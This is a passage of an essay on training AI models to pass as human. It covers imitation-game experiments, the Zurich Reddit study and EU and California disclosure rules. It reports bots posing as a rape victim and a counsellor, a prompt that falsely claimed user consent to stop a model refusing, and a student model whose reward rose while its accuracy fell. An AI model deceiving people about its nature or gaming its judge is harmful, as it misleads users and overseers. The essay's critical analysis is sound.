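Making this mistake convincingly takes some skill, because the program has to model how people add and where they make errors. A random wrong answer, such as 12, would look like a machine fault. But the verdict doesn't depend on whether the program can also calculate the right answer. If training destroyed its ability to add but left it able to produce plausible wrong totals, it would earn the same reward.

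In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford call trying to make a program pass as human silly, like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Early inventors had good reason to copy birds when they knew nothing else that flew, but aviation advanced once they stopped. Hayes and Ford argue that the most useful programs are valuable because they are unlike people, and that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless."

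Hayes and Ford's strongest argument is that a contestant has to think about the impression it makes. In Turing's original game, a man might know that American women tend to use more colour words than men, and so say "crimson" where he would normally say "red". He would be relying on a theory about women, which a woman naming the colour would not need. A program trained to win such games likewise learns to manage how it comes across, and Hayes and Ford say the result would be "an artificial con artist" instead of an artificial intelligence.

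They also say that the test can't measure partial progress, because a player who seems wrong in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* likewise calls the test all or nothing. This objection has aged badly. Jones and Bergen's judges took the various machines for human in anything from 21 to 73 per cent of games, so the score does have intermediate values. Whether they measure progress in anything besides impersonation is another matter, since GPT-4.5 covered most of that range with a change of prompt. (Hayes and Ford also misread Turing's 70 per cent forecast as the success rate he wanted from the machine.)

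The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque similarly argued in his 2013 lecture *On Our Best Behaviour* that the test rewarded tricks, such as jokes and changes of subject, because an open conversation leaves room for evasion. He preferred short questions that have a definite answer and require some knowledge of the world. For example, if a large ball crashed through a table because it was made of styrofoam, what was made of styrofoam? The answer is the table, but it becomes the ball if "styrofoam" is replaced with "steel".

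Turing's defenders can reply that a judge is free to ask Levesque's questions and to draw conclusions if the program jokes instead of answering. The argument about tricks also continued under Levesque's format. By about 2020, language models got roughly 90 per cent of such questions right, and researchers were debating whether the models had found shortcuts in the wording.

### Machines that imitate other machines

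Most of these objections depend on the person in the test, who is bad at sums, has a body and may be gullible. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, take the person out. In their Generalized Turing Test, a model B talks to an unknown partner, which half the time is another copy of B and half the time is a model A with instructions to imitate B. Then B has to say which it was. If p(A, B) is the probability that B is right, its advantage over guessing is

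d(A, B) = p(A, B) − ½

A passes against B, written A ≥ B, if this advantage, d, is no more than some small number ε. If B is right 55 per cent of the time, d is 0.05, so A passes when ε is 0.1 but fails when ε is 0. Turing's test is the special case in which B is a person.

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 of these games among nine language models. The table shows how often each model fooled the others, how often it was right as the model judge, and the average of the two. The last column gives each model's rank among the nine on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ordinary benchmarks.

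| Model | Fooled others | Right as judge | Average | Place on index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 7 |
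| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% | 9 |

The average puts the models in almost the same order as the index, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would be an identical order). This is surprising for a game with no set questions. But a trainer who rewards a program for fooling judges uses only the first column, and that column's rank correlation with the index is only 0.73. DeepSeek V3.2 fooled the others slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, although it is five places lower on the index. GPT-5.4 was by far the best impersonator, but it was hardly better than chance as a judge.

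The models' questions were also harder than people's. About 63 per cent of the models' conversations included a question about a subject such as mathematics, logic, science or code, while only 12 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games tested knowledge or reasoning. But 88 per cent of the models' conversations included questions about the partner's identity or style. When the researchers told the model judges to ignore such cues, most results between the three leading models stayed the same, but some changed, especially when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge.

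Passing doesn't give a neat scale of ability. On any scale, if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. With ε at 0, this held less than 60 per cent of the time. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that it must hold approximately under certain conditions, the main one being that B, when judging, sometimes asks its partner to imitate C and then judges the imitation as C would. If B does this with probability ζ, then A passes against C with

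ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

α and β are the margins by which A passes against B and B against C, γ allows for flaws in B's impression of C, and δ allows for confusion from nested instructions. If all four are 0.02 and B plays this game within a game half the time (ζ = 0.5), ε is 0.10, which is a useful guarantee. If B plays it only one time in twenty (ζ = 0.05), ε is 0.46, which is nearly worthless because a judge who is always right has an advantage of 0.5.

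Some failures also have nothing to do with ability. Suppose every copy of B knows a password and asks its partner for it. A will fail unless it has met B before, however clever it is. French's questions are similar, but they depend on having lived a human life instead of knowing a password. In a variant of the test, A can question a copy of B first. Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus went from easily detectable to nearly undetectable with this change, and in one set of games a single question was enough. Gemini was no more intelligent afterwards, but it had seen what it was supposed to copy.

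The comparison also covers nine finished models, mostly from different companies. A stronger model may be better at imitation because it is better at most things. That doesn't mean training a weak model to imitate would make it stronger.

### A small model trained to pass as a larger one

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* tests this directly. The student is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the teacher is the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash. The student answers a question, and the teacher says whether it wrote the answer itself. The teacher is both the judge and the target of the imitation, but it never supplies an answer of its own. In most of the subjects, its instructions also tell it to judge authorship rather than the answer's general quality.

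If p is the probability that the teacher claims the answer, the reward is

r = log p

The logarithm spreads out the rewards for answers that the teacher nearly always rejects, which helps a weak student. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 0.81 to 0.90 adds only 0.1. If the reward were p itself, both changes would add 0.09. In a pilot on mathematics and programming, training with log p as the reward raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, compared with 9.0 for p and 7.3 for a plain yes-or-no verdict. The pilot used only one training run for each reward, but it suggests that a judge who reports confidence is much more useful than one who gives only a verdict.

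The experimenters used GRPO to train separate students in four subjects: commonsense questions, school mathematics, Python programming and writing database queries. Each student went through 1,000 training questions twice, writing four answers to each question. It was then tested on new questions with checkable answers. For comparison, other students learned by copying the teacher's answers, by writing answers that the teacher judged correct, or by writing answers that an automatic checker confirmed. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

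| Subject | Before | Passing as teacher | Copying | Teacher says correct | Checker says correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 57.9% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Mathematics | 55.7% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| Programming | 38.8% | 44.3% | 41.6% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Databases | 47.9% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 40.6% | 59.0% |

The students rewarded for passing as the teacher gained 12.4, 13.0, 5.4 and 11.9 points. All twelve runs improved, and in every subject the method came within 3.1 points of the best alternative. (The 40.6 per cent for databases includes a run that scored zero because the student surrounded its queries with prose, which the checker rejected. The other two runs scored about 61.)

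Learning to fool a judge therefore made these students better at a different task, on a test the judge never saw. But the similar scores in mathematics suggest that all four methods may have drawn out skills the student already had, as reinforcement learning did in the *DeepSeekMath* tests.

### Why fooling the teacher helped

When asked whether it had written an answer, the teacher seems to have judged largely by whether the answer was right. When a student gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the right ones earned a higher average reward on 71 per cent of commonsense questions and 89 per cent of database questions, with the other two subjects in between. The teacher wasn't especially good at recognising its own work, and identified only 35 per cent of its commonsense answers as its own. The share of students' commonsense answers that it identified as its own rose only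 from 17.6 to 22.3 per cent, but the students' accuracy on those questions rose by more than 12 percentage points.

To separate correctness from style, the experimenters took 100 correct answers in each subject and edited them in two ways. One edit made the answer wrong but left most of the text unchanged, for instance by changing 796 to 797 or a plus sign to a minus. The other kept the answer correct but added a line such as "Candidate response" at the top. In mathematics, the error made the teacher about 12 times less likely to claim the answer, while the added line changed the probability by a factor of about 2. The two effects were closest on commonsense questions, where the factors were 3.5 and 1.9.

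This is good evidence that correctness affected the reward, but the comparison favors correctness. An answer that derives 796 and then reports 797 contradicts itself, and the teacher may have judged it not to be its own for that reason. In 31 of the 100 database answers, the edit replaced the whole query or made it return no rows, which would look odd from any author. The single added line is also a small change of style compared with what a student might discover over 8,000 answers.

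Some of the students' progress also came from being more convincing. In databases, the student learned to write better queries, but its wrong queries also became more persuasive. The average probability that the teacher would claim a wrong answer rose from 36–40 per cent on the first pass to 47–49 per cent on the second, while the probability for correct answers stayed near 95 per cent.

The experimenters then replaced the teacher with GPT-5 Mini, which doesn't expose its probabilities. They asked it for ten verdicts on each answer. If it claimed the answer m times, the reward was log((m + 1)/12), which is finite even when m is 0. With one run per subject, accuracy rose by 13.3 points in commonsense, 6.9 in programming and 15.6 in databases.

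In mathematics, accuracy fell from 55.7 to 33.1 per cent while the reward went up. GPT-5 Mini claimed 85 per cent of the student's answers at the start, which left little to learn, and 88 per cent at the end. The student had started writing its final answers in mathematical notation that the checker didn't accept, so the fall doesn't prove that it had become worse at arithmetic. A simple format check might have prevented the fall. But the problem didn't show up in the judge's verdicts, and a trainer who looked only at those would have seen a small improvement.

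A version closer to Turing's three-party test was worse because DeepSeek, when shown one of its own answers beside one of the student's, tended to pick whichever came first. Moving the student's answer from second place to first raised the probability that DeepSeek claimed it as its own by 54 to 69 percentage points, depending on the subject. The experimenters concluded that this arrangement couldn't provide a stable reward and didn't train on it.

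### Which way the gap runs

The experimenters define two gaps that explain when this method should work. The capability gap is

γ = target's accuracy − imitator's accuracy

and the distinguishability gap δ is how much more often the judge attributes the target's answers to the target than it does the imitator's. In mathematics, the teacher was right 96.3 per cent of the time and the student 55.7, so γ was 40.6 points. The teacher claimed 43 per cent of its own answers and 32 per cent of the student's, which makes δ 11 points. Training shrinks δ, and the hope is that γ will shrink with it.

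When the teacher is a person, closing the gap can make a program worse. Suppose people get sums like Turing's right 90 per cent of the time and a program always does, so γ is −10 points. To imitate people perfectly, the program would have to get one sum in ten wrong. The same training that improved the small student would teach this program human mistakes, such as forgetting to carry the one.

Nearly everything that distinguished ELIZA from a person was something it couldn't do, so its successors would have had to learn a great deal to fool a judge who asked good questions. A modern language model often gives itself away by knowing too much, answering too fast or being too polite. To seem human, it has to show less knowledge, slow down or be less polite. The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's judged-human rate added no ability. People are probably still better on some subjects, such as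 the fear that rock climbers talk about. Training on judges' verdicts could help the model there if judges asked about those subjects, but they mostly make small talk.

The student experiment therefore refutes Deutsch's narrow claim as a general rule about imitation. There can be a good reason to expect that a program which is harder to tell from its target is closer to it in ability. In the experiment, the reason was that the target was much better than the student, and the most noticeable thing about an answer was often whether it was right. But Deutsch was writing about people judging whether they were talking to a person, and a chat about the weather has no equivalent of a correct answer.

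Each exchange in the experiment was also a single reply, so the student never faced a follow-up question. In the games between models, Claude Opus spotted Gemini's imitation 40 per cent of the time after one exchange and 90 per cent after three or more. A student that can fool its teacher once may be easy to catch a minute later, and Deutsch's objection concerns how long it can keep a judge unsure. Longer exchanges might also make the training better, because a teacher that can ask follow-up questions can tell a correct answer from a lucky one. As a first step, the experimenters suggest letting the model judge choose the next question.

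Deutsch's broader claim is unaffected, since all four subjects have the fixed criteria of success that he thinks a general intelligence lacks. Language models make the claim less plausible than it was in 2019, because they do many things that nobody specified, even though their developers train them on fixed objectives. Deutsch can say that none of this is thinking in his sense, but he offers no test for such thinking.

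A direct test of the narrow claim would be fairly cheap, at about $40,000 for 50,000 human verdicts. Someone could give a model a reasoning test, train it on human verdicts from open conversation, and then test it again, each time telling it to do its best and not to play a person. If the score rose, Deutsch would be wrong about the case he described. If it fell, the trainer would still have to find out whether the model had lost reasoning ability or learned to hide it.

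## Consent and disclosure when bots pose as people online

Collecting 50,000 human verdicts by paying judges requires finding people who agree to take part. The online form of the proposal skips this step and uses strangers who don't know they are judging. This has an advantage, because people who expect a bot look for one. The chatbot MGonz had its longest argument with a man who never suspected he was talking to a program. Unsuspecting strangers react as people ordinarily do online, which is what a trainer would most like to measure. But they haven't agreed to take part, and asking them first would change how they react.

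### Players, archives and strangers

Making the conversation a game avoids the deception. People who played "Human or Not?" knew that their partner might be a bot, and they enjoyed guessing. They were presumably more suspicious than people in an ordinary chat room, so their verdicts were less natural. This may not matter much for training, since a program that gets past suspicious players should usually get past unsuspecting people too.

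Training on archived posts deceives nobody, because the program never posts anything. Wang and colleagues trained their user simulator on old Reddit threads and on chats that people had agreed to share for research. The Reddit users had published their comments but had not agreed to let a model imitate them. Researchers seldom seem to treat this as a question for an ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review of studies that used Reddit data, which found that only 13.9 per cent of them mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

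A live, unannounced bot gets the most natural reactions, but it deceives both the person who answers and everyone else who reads the thread. Psychologists who deceive their participants usually explain the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their data. A trainer can also explain afterwards, but can't easily let anyone withdraw, because by then the person's reaction has changed the model's weights. Removing its influence would mean restoring a copy of the model saved before that conversation and repeating all the later training.

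### The Zurich experiment

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. It has 3.8 million members, according to Ho (2025). On 26 April 2025 its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its users. The moderators knew only because the researchers had told them, as they had planned to do at the end of the study.

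Researchers posted a language model's comments on Reddit to test whether they would change people's minds. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

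The bots claimed to be people with relevant experience. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A second model read the posting histories of the people the bots answered and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the bots could tailor their arguments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the second model's instructions, which said that the users "have provided informed consent" and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented, and the researchers presumably included the claim to stop the model from refusing.

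The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The researchers later admitted that they had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The University of Melbourne's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and the researchers never sought approval for the switch to personal profiles.

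The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the project had yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologised and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them.

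PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the withdrawn draft claimed the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This figure is hard to interpret because, as the University of Melbourne article points out, the study didn't control for trolls or other bots, which may have been among the users it "persuaded". The experiment also measured persuasion, so a trainer can't use it to learn how often readers took the accounts for people.

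Even if each comment on r/changemyview had produced one clear verdict, the Zurich accounts would have needed more than nine years to collect 50,000 verdicts. Bots in a live training run would therefore have to post much faster or in many more places.

Posting too fast exposed an earlier bot. In 2020 an account called thegentlemetre answered questions on AskReddit, a large general forum, for more than a week before anyone realised it was a program. Some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (2020) describes how one user asked how anybody could write so many long, deep posts so rapidly. Philip Winston, a software engineer, investigated and concluded that the account ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. He found the writing itself convincing. A trainer could avoid this mistake by spreading the posts over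 many accounts, as the Zurich researchers did, but that creates more false identities.

### Counterfeit people

The moderators objected to more than the broken rule. One told Retraction Watch that they are happy to provide data to researchers who ask first, but that these researchers were manipulating members instead of observing them. They contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's work, which used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, worried about the forum's future, since members have less reason to argue there if they can't trust that they are arguing with people.

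The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a general version of this argument in a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*. A forged banknote works because people trust real ones, and if enough forgeries circulate, people stop trusting any of them. Dennett thought programs that pass as human would destroy trust in conversation in the same way, and that a democracy can't work if citizens don't know whom they are dealing with. He wanted it to be a crime to make counterfeit people or pass them on, as it is with counterfeit money.

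Some readers of the Retraction Watch article were unmoved. One asked why it mattered who wrote an argument if the argument was good, since everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. That is a fair point about arguments that readers can check for themselves, but a poor defence of the Zurich bots, which supported their arguments with invented experiences. People also lie about their lives online, but a program can keep up far more false lives than one person can.

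Dennett's argument is about scale, so it is only a slight objection to a single study but a much stronger one to training. The deception in a study ends when the study does, whereas a successful training run leaves behind a program that is better at deceiving people. Judges who volunteer to be fooled for five minutes can't consent on behalf of the people the program talks to later, so their consent doesn't remove this objection.

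Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person is "by construction well suited to impersonation", and that criminals could use one to fake messages from real people or commit fraud on a large scale. They recommend better detectors and watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. Neither would stop a determined impostor. The researchers published their code and started from a small open model, so anyone who repeats the training can leave the watermark out. Training can also teach a program to fool a detector, as it can with any model used as a judge.

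There is still a good case for research on programs that pass as human, since user simulators have legitimate uses. The Zurich researchers said that platforms need to know how persuasive bots are to defend against them. But most of this work doesn't require unsuspecting strangers. Wang and colleagues used archives, and Jones and Bergen used judges who knew they were taking part in a Turing test. Volunteers are least useful for studying how people behave when they suspect nothing, and research on that behavior also raises the most serious ethical problem.

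*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias, calls the Zurich experiment unethical without reservation, but defends experiments that researchers conduct openly on online platforms. They presumably worry that the scandal will discredit open experiments too.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rule on bots that pose as people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use, to design it so that people who talk to it learn that it is AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it didn't postpone this duty. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an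 alert from the law firm Goodwin, confirms that the amendments didn't change the substance of the transparency rules. The one concession gives providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August four more months to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets Article 50. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They list bots on social networks among the systems covered. People must be told that they are dealing with a bot by their first interaction with it, and a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. The bot must also disclose what it is whenever somebody asks. That rule conflicts with training on judges' verdicts, since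 some judges ask outright whether they are talking to a bot, and a bot that told them the truth would lose.

The Act makes an exception when it is obvious that the other party is an AI, but a program trained to pass as human could hardly qualify, because the Commission limits the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt".

A company that trained a future product on people in the EU who didn't know they were talking to a bot would therefore probably break the law. The Act exempts tests before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. It also covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their system's output.

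A university might be allowed to train a bot this way without disclosure, because the Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. In the Commission's example, which is close to a Turing test, researchers studying whether people can tell an AI from a human in a spoken conversation don't have to tell them which it is. An experiment like Zurich's could qualify too. Research ethics would still apply, as would data protection law, under which inferring strangers' ethnicity and politics from their posts would raise hard questions. The exemption also ends as soon as anyone uses the system for another purpose, so a laboratory couldn't train a bot this way and then release it without disclosure.

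Hobbyists are harder to place. The exemption for purely personal activity covers people who use an AI system, not providers, and someone who builds his own bot and lets it loose in a chat room may count as a provider. (A modern MGonz might escape for a different reason, because the guidelines don't treat simple rule-based replies as AI.)

Even a game with willing players could create disclosure problems for a company. The Commission rejects vague notices such as "Services on this website use AI", and it isn't clear whether "your partner may be a bot" is specific enough when the bot then denies being one. A court might well accept that notice, since the players agreed to play on those terms. The Commission's guidelines don't discuss such games.

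### California and the forums

California's bot law, in effect since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a Californian online about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A training run that only collects verdicts does neither, so this law wouldn't forbid it. A bot that argued about a ballot measure shortly before polling day would be more likely to violate it.

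A later California law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The operator must give clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. This would forbid training a bot, unannounced, by having it befriend people and keep returning to them. It would probably not affect training a bot that argues only once with each stranger on a forum. California's law on labelling AI-generated content covers images, video and sound, but not text.

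Reddit's rules would forbid the run whether a company or a university was behind it. Lee said the Zurich experiment violated the site's user agreement as well as the forum's rules, and a moderator cited a site-wide ban on misleading impersonation. Reddit can enforce these rules only against accounts it finds, and it says it didn't know about the experiment until it was over. Other forums set their own rules, and the owner of a small chat server could allow the bots.

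One reader of the Retraction Watch article suggested asking forum members whether they would accept deceptive research posts in general, without telling them when the posts would appear or who would write them. She took the idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, who argued that people can consent to a type of secret, such as war plans, without knowing the secret itself. The reader also proposed that researchers start their own forum with permissive rules, but expected that too few people would join. The popularity of "Human or Not?" suggests that more people might join than she expected.
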